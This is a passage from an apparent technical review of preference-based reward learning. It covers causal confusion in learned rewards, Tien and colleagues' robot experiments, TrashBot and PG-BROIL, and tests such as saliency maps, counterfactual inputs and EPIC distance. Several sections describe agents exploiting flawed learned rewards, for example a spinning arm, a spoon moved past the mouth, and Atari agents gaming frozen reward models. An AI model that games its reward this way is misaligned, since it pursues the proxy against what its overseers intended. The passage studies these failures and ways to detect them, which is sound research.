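Some of the features listed as distractors do bear on the true reward. In Lunar Lander, the only distractor is the craft's angular velocity. But the true reward is the change in a score from one step to the next, and the score falls by 100 for every radian of tilt. A craft rotating towards upright gains reward at that moment, so its angular velocity legitimately helps to predict the reward. In Feeding, the spoon's current position is listed as a distractor, although the formula for the true reward uses both the current and the previous position.

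### Comparisons from a simulated judge

Tien and colleagues generated preference labels with a program. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then produced trajectories by replacing each of its actions with a random one with probability ε, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. More noise lowers the true return on average, so the trajectories ranged from expert to very poor. The program compared every pair of trajectories and, except in the experiments on label noise, labeled the one with the higher true return as preferred.

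Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. Another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 comparisons for testing.

The largest data set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but, if the judge never errs, only about 14 times as much information. All the comparisons among its 324 trajectories then amount to a single ranking, which takes at most 2,240 bits to write down (log₂ 324!). A ranking of the smallest set's 40 trajectories takes at most 159 bits.

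The reward model can also use the noise level as a shortcut, because noise affects nearly everything about a trajectory, including the distance to the target and the jerkiness of the joints. If the 324 trajectories were divided evenly among the six noise levels, 84% of the comparisons would involve two different levels. A reward model could get many of these right by detecting any sign of random behaviour. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the causes of the reward.

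The failures probably don't depend on the use of noisy expert trajectories. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues also tried T-REX's method, which takes trajectories from a policy at several stages of its training. The resulting policies did no better than those trained on comparisons of noisy expert trajectories.

The reward model in the main experiment was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Policies then trained on its output for a million time steps.

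### High test accuracy and bad policies

The reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons correctly predicted 96.6% of the test comparisons in Reacher, 97.6% in Feeding and 92.8% in Itch Scratching. The table shows the policies' results, averaged over three random seeds. The last column is the reward model's predicted return, which is only comparable within a task.

| Task | Policy trained on | Success rate | True return | Predicted return |
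|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | learned reward | 0.100 | −42.7 | 45.0 |
| Reacher | true reward | 0.827 | −5.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | learned reward | 0.603 | −27.4 | 277.2 |
| Feeding | true reward | 0.990 | 128.9 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | learned reward | 0.013 | −47.2 | 16.6 |
| Itch Scratching | true reward | 0.970 | 248.4 | 10.3 |

In every task, the reward model gave its own bad policy a higher return than the good policy, so policy training was not at fault. Even the smallest gap, 6.3 in Itch Scratching, corresponds under the Bradley–Terry formula to a 0.998 probability that a judge would prefer the bad policy's behaviour.

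Training and test accuracy were also similar. The researchers conclude that the models did not overfit and that they had enough data and a large enough network. The conclusion about overfitting is sound for comparisons like those in the training data, but the Feeding results below cast some doubt on whether the network was large enough.

### The spinning arm

In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folds the arm and spins it very fast. The reward model had learned that folding the arm was bad, and it gave a test trajectory in which the arm only folded a lower return than one in which the arm reached the target. But it gave the spinning arm a far higher return than either.

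To find out why, the researchers made a gradient saliency map, which shows how much the predicted reward changes with each input, and a map of how widely each input varied during the policy's run. In the training data, joint velocity correlated slightly with the true reward, and the model had learned a slightly positive weight on both velocities. These weights had little effect at normal joint speeds, but the spinning arm's velocities were far outside that range.

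As an invented example, suppose the model gives 0.02 reward per unit of velocity. If velocities in the training data are mostly below 2, velocity changes the reward by less than 0.04 on most steps, too little to make the model get many comparisons wrong. A velocity of 45 would add 0.9 per step, or 45 over Reacher's standard 50 steps. The model's actual predicted return for the policy was 45.0.

The model also made two mistakes that kept it from giving the spin a low reward. It gave more reward when the fingertip was further from the target along one axis, and it didn't penalise torque. In the standard version of Reacher, the fingertip can never be more than about 0.41 from the target, so distance can lower the return by at most about 20 points over an episode. At least half of the policy's true return of −42.7 must therefore come from the torque penalty.

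### The spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the learned reward correctly ranked spilling food below feeding the patient, but it encouraged the robot to move the spoon towards the back of the head and beyond. This is the signed-distance mistake described earlier, in which the model misuses a genuinely causal feature.

The table shows the problem for a simplified reward that depends only on how far the spoon is in front of the lips.

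| Position of the spoon | Signed distance d | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm in front of the lips | 40 | −40 | −40 |
| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the lips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two rewards agree wherever the spoon is in front of the face, and nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from there. A neural network could easily represent −|d|, but it needs examples from both sides of the mouth to learn that the reward falls after d = 0. Without them, a network of the type used here tends to continue in a straight line. A plot of the training data showed that states with low reward were far more common on one side of the mouth than on the other, so the straight line fitted the data well.

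The policy still succeeded in 60% of its episodes, presumably because a spoon moving toward the back of the head often passes the mouth.

### The circling arm

In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the skin within a certain radius of the itch, is more than a certain distance from its previous point of contact, and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, including the tool's previous position and force.

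The model learned a much simpler rule, predicting higher reward as two components of the action increased. These components correspond to two joints of the robot's arm. The policy turned the last section of the arm in a circle while keeping the tool near the itch, which scored well under the learned reward but almost never counted as scratching. Tien and colleagues call this another type of flailing, which the model had correctly rated as bad in the test data. The model also repeated the mistake from Feeding, using a signed difference in position instead of a distance.

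The saliency map suggests why the learned reward missed the scratching motion. The gradient for each input stayed almost constant over time, but the gradient for the tool's movement should change when the tool touches the skin, because the importance of that movement depends on contact. The researchers suspect that networks tend to learn a few variables that correlate with reward throughout a trajectory, and then fail to learn a relationship in which many variables matter only in certain situations.

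### HalfCheetah and the effect of more data

In HalfCheetah, larger data sets largely stopped the learned reward from rating a bad policy above a good one. With 52,326 comparisons, it gave a higher return to the policy trained on the true reward than to the policy trained on the learned reward. The policy trained on the learned reward still did badly, with a success rate of 0.330. Tien and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which failed to find behaviour that the learned reward would have rated higher.

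More data probably helped because HalfCheetah's standard reward is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and forward speed is one of the standard inputs. Running faster than the expert is still better, so a model that extrapolates linearly beyond its training data gets the right answer. In Feeding, the same extrapolation leads the robot to move the spoon past the mouth.

The result shows only that the HalfCheetah reward model ranked one good policy above one bad one, not that its reward was sound. A longer search could still find behaviour with an even higher predicted return but a low true return.

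### Removing the distractors

For a reward model that receives measurements, removing inputs is the equivalent of masking. In Reacher, policies did far better when the reward model did not receive the eight distractors. With 7,140 comparisons, performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing the distractors also slightly raised validation and test accuracy, so the data contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant, but the model had not learned enough from it.

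In Feeding, removing the distractors didn't help because, according to the paper, the main spurious correlation involves the difference between spoon and mouth, which is a causal input and so was kept. In Itch Scratching, the reward model didn't produce a policy that scratched, even with the distractors removed, perfect labels, more data, a larger network and every causal input available.

A designer can also remove too much. If the spoon's current position were removed along with the other distractors in the Feeding task, the model could no longer compare it with the previous position to calculate the spoon's movement, which the true reward depends on. The researchers could check their list of distractors against the formula for the true reward, but designers can't do this outside benchmarks.

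### Larger networks

A larger network can represent more complicated rewards, but it can also fit more coincidences. Tien and colleagues compared networks of several sizes, the largest with four hidden layers of 256 units. Policies improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher with the same number of comparisons, they improved at first, then became worse than with the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse, which did not surprise the researchers because larger networks usually need more data.

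### Mistakes in the labels

All the results so far come from a judge who makes no mistakes. Tien and colleagues also tested four kinds of label noise. They analysed in most detail the noise from a "stochastic" judge, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes most of its mistakes on pairs with similar true returns.

This judge got only about 2.7% of the 7,140 comparisons wrong and 2.9% of the 52,326. The noise still led to worse policies, and more data made them worse. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than models trained on less data that reached 98.5%. In Feeding, noise and distractors together did more damage than noise alone.

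The finding about data is odd because the training procedure also assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, so in theory mistakes of this kind should average out as comparisons accumulate. However, the number of trajectories grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons, and all the trajectories come from the same six noise levels. The mistakes also occur in pairs where the two trajectories are about equally good. General signs of randomness don't help to rank those pairs, so the model has to rely on finer differences, such as how close the spoon is to the mouth. Mistakes there may remove some of the little evidence that distinguishes the causes from their correlates. This is a possible explanation that the paper does not test.

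### Hidden causes in Feeding

In the Feeding task, the simulator's default inputs leave out some of the causes of the true reward, such as what happens to the food. The policy trained on the reward model had a success rate of 0.973 when that model received all the causal inputs and 0.040 when it received only the default inputs.

The robot with the poor reward model moved the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The model's inputs included the distance between spoon and mouth, but not whether there was anything on the spoon. It compensated for the missing inputs by putting too much weight on part of the distance, one joint angle and two components of the action.

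Reinforcement learning on the true reward produced a good feeding policy from the default inputs, because the agent could tell from the reward when it had spilled something. The problem was that the reward model could not see the food. This supports choosing the inputs of the reward model and the policy separately, and it suggests that masks can do harm when they hide causes, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

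### Why the same reward succeeded in one test and failed in another

The success rate of 97.3% seems to contradict the main table. The reward model for Feeding in that table also had all the causal inputs, perfect labels and 52,326 comparisons, but its policy succeeded in only 60.3% of episodes. Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The most likely reason is network size. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each policy strayed from the reward model's training data, and reported 4.732 for the reward model with all the causal inputs. The same value appears in a second table, for Feeding with distractors and perfect labels, and apparently in a third, for Feeding with a network of three hidden layers of 256 units, so the three tables probably describe the same reward model. The reward model in the main table had layers of only 128 and 64 units, and Feeding with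 the largest data set is the only case where bigger networks steadily helped.

If this is correct, the failure in the main table happened partly because the network was too small, even though its training and test accuracy were both about 98%. In that case, similar training and test accuracy doesn't show that a network is large enough, because the small network had found a rule that worked equally well on both sets.

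The distractor experiment in Feeding would also need a different explanation. The model with distractors would already have produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time, so removing the distractors could barely have improved it. The paper's explanation, that the spurious correlation involved a causal input, would apply to the small network but not to this model.

Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each result averages only three seeds. Comparing the small and large networks on the same data would resolve this.

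### An indicator for scratching

Itch Scratching needed a different remedy. Tien and colleagues wrote a short rule that checks whether the robot has just made a valid scratch and gave the result to the reward model as an extra input called "scratched". The resulting policies performed much better.

This confirms that the model had failed to learn the combination of conditions that counts as scratching. It could learn from comparisons that scratching is good when its input included a single number indicating when scratching occurred, but it couldn't compute that number from the tool's position and force.

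The "scratched" input plays roughly the same role for the reward model as the score display did in Seaquest, except that it is a real cause of the reward. The remedy is hard to use in practice, because anyone who can write a program that detects a valid scratch already has most of a hand-written reward. For tasks such as cleaning a table, the indicator would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps a separate model trained to recognise particular events.

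### The trash-collecting robot

Tien and colleagues cite earlier anecdotal evidence of causal confusion in preference learning, including a simple navigation task called TrashBot. The task comes from *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with their study. A simulated robot had to pick up pieces of trash in a white area while avoiding the grey area at its edge. The reward was a weighted sum of three yes-or-no inputs: being in the grey area (GRAY), being in the white area (WHITE) and picking up a piece of trash (TRASH).

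One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to produce three pairs of trajectories. The judge's preferences between them were meant to teach that picking up trash is good and entering the grey area is bad. Being in the white area correlated with being preferred, but it wasn't a reason for any of the preferences. Three comparisons are far too few to determine three weights, so many different rewards fit them equally well.

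The table shows the average results over 10 seeds, with 100 test episodes of 100 steps each.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Preference learning with a single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX, average of many rewards | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

PG-BROIL is the paper's own method. It starts from the same sample of possible rewards as Bayesian REX, but trains the policy to maximise

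λ · (average return over all the sampled rewards) + (1 − λ) · (average return over the worst 1 − α of them)

where the "worst" rewards are those under which the current policy does worst. In this task, λ was 0.8 and α was 0.95. The effect is easy to see with the coin and the lamp. Suppose that the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally probable. The honest run earns 5 under both. The switch run earns 0 under the first and 12 under the second, an average of 6, so a policy that maximises the average would flip the switch. The formula gives the switch run 0.8 · 6 + 0.2 · 0 = 4.8, and the honest run wins.

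Javed and colleagues inspected the learned weights to explain the results. The best-fitting reward put a large weight on TRASH and a small positive one on WHITE. They hypothesise that the policy trained on it got stuck earning the small, steady reward for staying in the white area. Bayesian REX penalised the grey area but gave WHITE and TRASH roughly equal weights, so picking up a piece of trash was worth about as much as one step in the white area. Many of the rewards that PG-BROIL considered had negative weights on WHITE, so waiting there was not a safe way to earn reward.

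This is weaker evidence for reward misidentification than it first appears. Every episode has 100 steps, and the white and grey areas seem to cover the whole floor. If the robot spends W steps in the white area and collects T pieces of trash, and the weights on WHITE, GRAY and TRASH are a, g and c, the predicted return is

a·W + g·(100 − W) + c·T = 100g + (a − g)·W + c·T

A positive weight on WHITE therefore has the same effect as the penalty on GRAY that the judge wanted. The policy with the highest predicted return would still collect as much trash as it could without leaving the white area.

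The table supports this. PG-BROIL's policy collected more trash and spent more time in the white area than the policy trained on the single best-fitting reward. The best-fitting reward gave both a positive weight, so it would almost certainly rank PG-BROIL's policy higher. By Tien and colleagues' test, the failure was therefore in training the policy. The steady reward for being in the white area probably made the task harder to learn without making bad behaviour optimal.

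A second experiment in the same paper better shows how a reward can go wrong where data are missing. Javed and colleagues used a version of Reacher with a round area on the table that was never near the target and that the arm never entered in the demonstrations. The comparisons did not settle whether entering the area was good or bad, and its sampled weights ranged from −1 to +1. Both the best-fitting reward and the average reward happened to give it a positive weight.

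The researchers then moved the target, so that the area sometimes lay between the arm and its goal. The policy trained on the best-fitting reward spent 28.4 of 200 steps in the area and 16.8 at the target. PG-BROIL's policy spent 1.7 steps in the area and 102.0 at the target. Bayesian REX's policy spent nearly as long at the target, 94.5 steps, but spent 13.5 in the area. The results varied widely between episodes and come from only three seeds, so the differences between the better methods are uncertain.

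They also trained policies on three comparisons of play in the Atari game Boxing. The best-fitting and average rewards gave credit for hitting the opponent but did not account for the risk of being hit. This is an omitted cause rather than a spurious cue. PG-BROIL's policy finished an average of 23.9 points ahead of its opponent, while no other method averaged more than 1.7.

### Later evidence

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiments by Tien and colleagues or a challenge to them. Later support comes from other tasks and other kinds of data.

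The closest study is the grid-world one by Chen and colleagues, which added more kinds of cue to the glass of water. In one task, the goal is usually at the same spot during training. In another, the agent has to pick up a key that is usually yellow, while the other objects usually aren't. The cue holds in 90% of the training environments and disappears in testing. Chen and colleagues built these tasks because they consider the standard benchmarks hard to use for this purpose, although Reacher with extra inputs had worked well enough for Tien and colleagues.

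Standard preference learning was unreliable in a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava to reach its goal, with an average return of 8.70 over five seeds and a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen and colleagues' method, which chooses its comparisons more carefully, averaged 17.65 with a standard deviation of 1.97. They describe the statistical evidence for their improvement as "not particularly strong". The standard method's large spread suggests that three seeds, the number used for the main robot results, are few for measuring how often a reward model goes wrong.

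Hwang and colleagues build on the finding about distractors and stress what happens after training. They argue that a learned reward can fail when a policy exploits the distractors and also when the distractors change or disappear, as in their example of the red and blue boxes.

The results of *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* are consistent with missing data having contributed to the Feeding failure. When the data contained only corrections to the robot's movements, all the models learned the wrong thing about the laptop. When the data included examples in which the laptop had moved, one model, which represents the relations between objects, learned something close to the true rule. Moving the laptop separates the object from its location, just as a few trajectories with the spoon behind the patient's head would separate the signed distance from the actual distance.

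## Tests that reveal a spurious cue in a reward model

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by training a policy and watching what it did, which can take a million time steps or more. Other tests take less compute because they need only the reward model and some inputs. They can suggest that a model relies on a spurious cue, and sometimes confirm it, but they can't show how much harm the cue will do once an agent trains on the reward.

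### Accuracy on held-out data

The easiest test is to measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. If those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, this test can't show whether the model relies on a cause or its correlate, because the two still occur together.

Accuracy is more informative when the cue and the cause no longer go together in the test data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a task in which a language model sees five foods, four from one category and one from another, and has to pick the odd one out. In the training data, the four matching foods always came from the same category, such as fruit, so a reward model could get every answer right by preferring anything that isn't fruit. When the four matching foods came from a different category, a model trained this way often did no better than chance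 (20%).

The researchers planted the cue, so they knew which category to switch. Someone testing a robot's reward model would have to suspect colour before adding pairs with a large blue box and a small red one. Sorting the test comparisons by type of failure exposed Robometer's trouble with wrong drawers, but this also requires the tester to suspect which types of failure matter.

### Gradient saliency maps

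A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the predicted reward responds to a tiny change in each input. For a transition from state s to state s′ under action a, the map consists of the derivatives ∂R/∂(s, a, s′), one for each input number. The researcher computes them by passing the transition through the network and backpropagating from the predicted reward to the inputs, with the weights held fixed.

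An input with a small gradient can still dominate the reward if it varies a lot. Its effect is roughly

(∂R/∂xᵢ) · (range of xᵢ)

This is why Tien and colleagues needed a second map, showing how much each input varied, to explain the spinning arm in Reacher. They made it from a run of the policy trained on the learned reward. The training data contained few joint speeds as high as the spinning arm's, so a researcher with only those data could easily have dismissed the small gradient.

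A gradient that stays the same throughout a run can also be a warning sign. In the Feeding task, the gradient for the spoon's signed distance was almost constant, whereas with a correct reward the gradient's sign would flip as soon as the spoon passed the mouth.

The method suits inputs that each mean something on their own, such as a joint angle. In a game screen, changing one pixel rarely matters, because objects cover many pixels. Michaud and colleagues used gradients for a small grid world and occlusion maps for Atari. They also tried more elaborate techniques, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly in their setting.

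### Occlusion maps

An occlusion map records how much the output changes when the researcher hides part of the image. Michaud's team used a version from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which hides things by blurring them. Let I be the frame and A a copy of the whole frame blurred with a Gaussian filter 3 pixels wide. M is a soft round mask centred on pixel (i, j), which fades to almost nothing about 15 pixels away. The edited frame is

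I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

so it is blurred around (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. With a reward model in place of the networks that Greydanus's team studied, the saliency of that spot is

½ · [R(I) − R(I′)]²

The program repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 edited copies of an 80-by-80 frame, and lays the resulting map over the frame. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square would add new edges and colours that the network might react to.

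Blurring mainly removes information about where things are, so the map can miss cues that don't depend on position. For example, blurring the middle of a dark gripper leaves it dark, so the map could understate a model's reliance on the gripper's colour. The map could also miss a cue that appears twice on the screen, because the network can still use one copy while the other is blurred. A dark region on the map is therefore weaker evidence that the model ignores that region than a bright region is that the model relies on it.

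Occlusion maps can reveal an agent's reliance on a cue when watching it play does not. Greydanus's team added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games, which encoded an expert policy's most likely move. They trained some agents to copy the expert with these hints, and others with random values in the same pixels. After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games.

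The team also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 48% chose the agent that used the hints and 36% chose the other. With the maps, the figures were 26% and 58%. All these agents were policies, not reward models. Because the researchers had planted the cue, the test shows that the maps can find a strong cue in a known place, but not that they find most cues.

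Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, altered the displayed score in the Atari game Amidar while a trained policy played. The policy's results fell by differing amounts, but the saliency maps stayed much the same. They recommend using such maps only to generate hypotheses, and found that only 3 of 46 claims based on saliency maps in earlier papers came with further experimental evidence.

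### Counterfactual inputs

A researcher can test whether a reward model relies on a suspected cue by editing an input and passing it to the model. The reward should not change when only non-causal attributes of the input change, a criterion that *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a paper on language models, calls causal invariance.

Michaud's team used this method in an 11 by 11 grid world. The goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the true reward was 1 when the agent reached the goal block and covered it, and 0 otherwise. They trained the reward model by regression on an expert's transitions, giving it greyscale images of the states before and after each step, s and s′.

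The program that computes the true reward finds the goal block in s and checks whether the agent covers it in s′. But the gradients were far larger for s′ than for s, so the model was very unlikely to be doing the same. The researchers guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. This rule fits the training data because the block disappears from view only when the agent stands on it.

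They then built transitions by hand that would distinguish the two rules:

| Edited transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | a large negative number |

The first two results are strong evidence because they matched the values that the guess predicted in advance. A change in output alone would be weaker evidence, since an edited input is often unlike anything in the training data and a network can respond oddly to it for many reasons. It is unlikely to give exactly the predicted wrong answer twice by accident.

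The third result shows that the guess was incomplete. The model seems to start from about 1 and subtract some amount for each visible goal block. With only one goal block, as in the training data, this gives the same outputs as the guessed rule.

### Wrong outputs and a good policy

The researchers next tested the reward model in a world that always had goal blocks in both corners. It gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward was 1, and slightly negative values everywhere else, where the true reward was 0. Yet policies trained on the learned reward got almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

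If the slightly negative value is −0.1, the learned reward is 0 at a goal and −0.1 elsewhere, which equals one tenth of the true reward minus 0.1 per step. Dividing by ten doesn't change which policy is best. Subtracting a constant doesn't either if all episodes have the same length. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the subtraction only gives the agent another reason to reach it quickly.

A counterfactual test can prove that a reward model uses the wrong feature without showing that a policy trained on it will misbehave. Michaud's team calls its methods conservative because they flag many differences that don't matter. The tests can also miss differences that do matter, and the team warns that the methods could give engineers a false sense of security.

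The same reward model would fail in a slightly different environment. Michaud's team imagines one with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. No goal block would then be visible, so the model would output about 1 at every later step, and the agent would learn to go to the object and get a true return of 0. To predict this failure, a tester has to know both what the model computes and what the agent can do in its environment.

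### Whether the reward model prefers its own bad policy

When a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, the fault may lie in the reward model or in the reinforcement learning. To find out which, Tien's team checked whether the reward model predicted a higher return for that policy or for one trained on the true reward. If it predicts a higher return for the bad policy, the reward model is at fault, and otherwise the reinforcement learning is.

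In Reacher, Feeding, Itch Scratching and Lunar Lander, the reward model preferred its own worse policy with all three sizes of data set. In HalfCheetah, the verdict depended on the amount of data:

| Comparisons | Predicted return, own policy | Predicted return, good policy | True return, own policy | True return, good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
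| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

With 780 comparisons, the failure came from the reward model. With 7,140, the model rated the two policies almost equally, and with 52,326, the failure came from reinforcement learning. True return alone would have made the reward model trained on the largest data set look like the worst.

The test needs a policy that is known to be good, which usually requires having the true reward. Otherwise, a person's demonstration could stand in for it. But if the learned policy had a higher predicted return than the demonstration, that would not prove the reward is wrong, since T-REX policies often did beat their demonstrations. Someone would have to watch the learned policy to judge whether it was better.

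### Predicted and true return during training

A divergence between predicted and true return can reveal a spurious cue while an agent is still training. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful Atari runs and used them to train new agents from scratch for 50 million steps. In none of the nine games did the new agents do significantly better than agents that had trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier because it no longer changes while the agent learns.

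The agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted return rose sharply while the game score fell sharply, because they had found behaviour that the model scored too highly. The curves show one run per game.

The agents were not exploiting the score display, which had been blacked out. The researchers attribute the failures to badly timed rewards. A label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, so the model can predict the label correctly without assigning the reward to the correct step. In an invented example, if the model rewards approaching a key instead of picking it up, an agent could approach the key, back away and approach it again indefinitely. In addition, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye rarely give points, so in many pairs neither clip contains a reward and the label is a tie.

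Earlier checks had been encouraging. Ibarz's team plotted the predicted reward against the true reward, summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, so that perfect agreement would put all the points on a straight line. Where a program had supplied the labels, the models generally came reasonably close, especially over the longer stretches. But the plots showed the behaviour of agents that had trained together with the reward model, and the new agents looked for rewards outside that behaviour.

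The plots also exposed a problem with human judges. In Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart sometimes earned a higher learned reward. The network had learned what the judges wanted, which differed from the game's score. Either this or a spurious cue can produce a gap between predicted and true return, so telling them apart requires checking the videos, the labels or a saliency map.

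Ibarz's team found that when judges kept labelling new clips during training, the reward model's predicted return sometimes rose while the game score fell, especially with noisy labels, but the score recovered. They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

### EPIC distance

A good policy doesn't prove that its reward is good. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A is out of reach after deployment, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

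They propose comparing the learned reward with the true reward directly, without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores differences that can't change the best policy. One such difference is potential shaping, a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) per step, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Along a trajectory, these bonuses cancel except for those of the first and last states. EPIC removes them by converting each reward R to a standard form:

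C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E for the average over them. EPIC then calculates ρ, the correlation between the standard forms of the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

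Two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards have a distance of 0.707, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

EPIC compares rewards by correlation, which ignores constants, so the distance between a reward and the same reward with 0.01 added at every step is 0. That is correct in an endless task, for which Gleave's team designed the measure. It is wrong in a game that the agent can prolong, because the constant is then a bonus for survival, and EPIC would miss this simplest kind of time cue.

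### Which states to compare

The EPIC distance depends on the coverage distribution, and a spurious cue can make it misleadingly small. In the simplified Feeding example, the true reward was −|d| and the learned reward was −d, where d is the distance in centimetres from the lips to the spoon, positive in front of the face. Both rewards depend only on the state reached, so converting them to the standard form only subtracts a constant, and their correlation can be computed directly from the original rewards.

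| Spoon positions compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The same four, plus −10, −20, −30 and −40 | 0 | 0.707 |
| −10, −20, −30 and −40 only | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward looks perfect on the positions in the training data, but it is the exact opposite of the true reward on the positions behind the head, where the policy goes.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to test this weakness. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows how far Mirage and two learned rewards are from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. The last column shows the average true return of policies trained on each reward, over nine seeds. Policies trained on the true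 reward got −5.2.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned with AIRL (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random data or expert data alone, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences, though it trains far worse policies. A mixture of the two exposes it because the expert's moves get the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it away from the goal. Gleave et al. recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and note that any test based only on a reward's outputs is limited by the transitions it covers.

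The paper also proves a bound on regret, the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if either reward's best policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. If one of these policies spends all its time in a state that makes up one in 10,000 of the compared transitions, K is at least 10,000 and the bound is useless. Even if K is 1, the remaining constants multiply to 1,600 at a discount factor of 0.99. The bound guarantees that regret goes to 0 as the distance does, but it gives little information at a distance of 0.2.

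Later work found further limits. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC has "soundness", a stricter guarantee than the one above. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the exact calculation needs every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers have to work with samples.

### EPIC distances for misidentified rewards

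Tien's team calculated EPIC distances between learned and true rewards, first on the reward model's training states and then on states from reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Distance on training states | Distance on policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Two layers, of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
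| Default inputs only | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All causal inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The larger network was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on the training states but further from it on the states the policy visited. Converting the distances to correlations with the true reward gives 0.91 on the training states and 0 on the policy's states for the larger network, and 0.89 and 0.28 for the smaller one. Noisy labels produced the same reversal on a smaller scale.

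The gap between the two networks on the training states is small, and the paper doesn't report the gap's spread or which task it comes from. The reversal with noisy labels comes from the Feeding task and is an average over three seeds.

When causes were hidden from the reward model, the distance was already large on the training states, because a model that can't detect the food gives wrong rewards even for familiar behaviour. A spurious correlate, by contrast, predicts reward well for familiar behaviour.

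The measured distance also depends on which policy the states come from. The model with perfect labels and the model with all the causal inputs are probably the same one, since their distances on the training states match. Yet their distances on the policy's states are 0.130 and 0.309, presumably because those states came from different policies.

### Estimating distribution shift

Outside benchmarks, researchers can't calculate the EPIC distance to the true reward, but they can still measure how far a policy has moved from the reward model's training data. Tien's team did this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

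They sampled 50 trajectories from the training data and 50 from the trained policy, and split them into pairs of observation and action. They then trained a classifier, much like the discriminator in adversarial imitation, to tell which set a pair came from. Write p for how common a pair is in the training data and q for how common it is in the policy's behaviour. The ideal classifier's log-odds are log(p/q), so averaging its outputs gives estimates of two quantities:

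KL(p‖q) = average of log(p/q) over the training data

KL(q‖p) = average of log(q/p) over the policy's data

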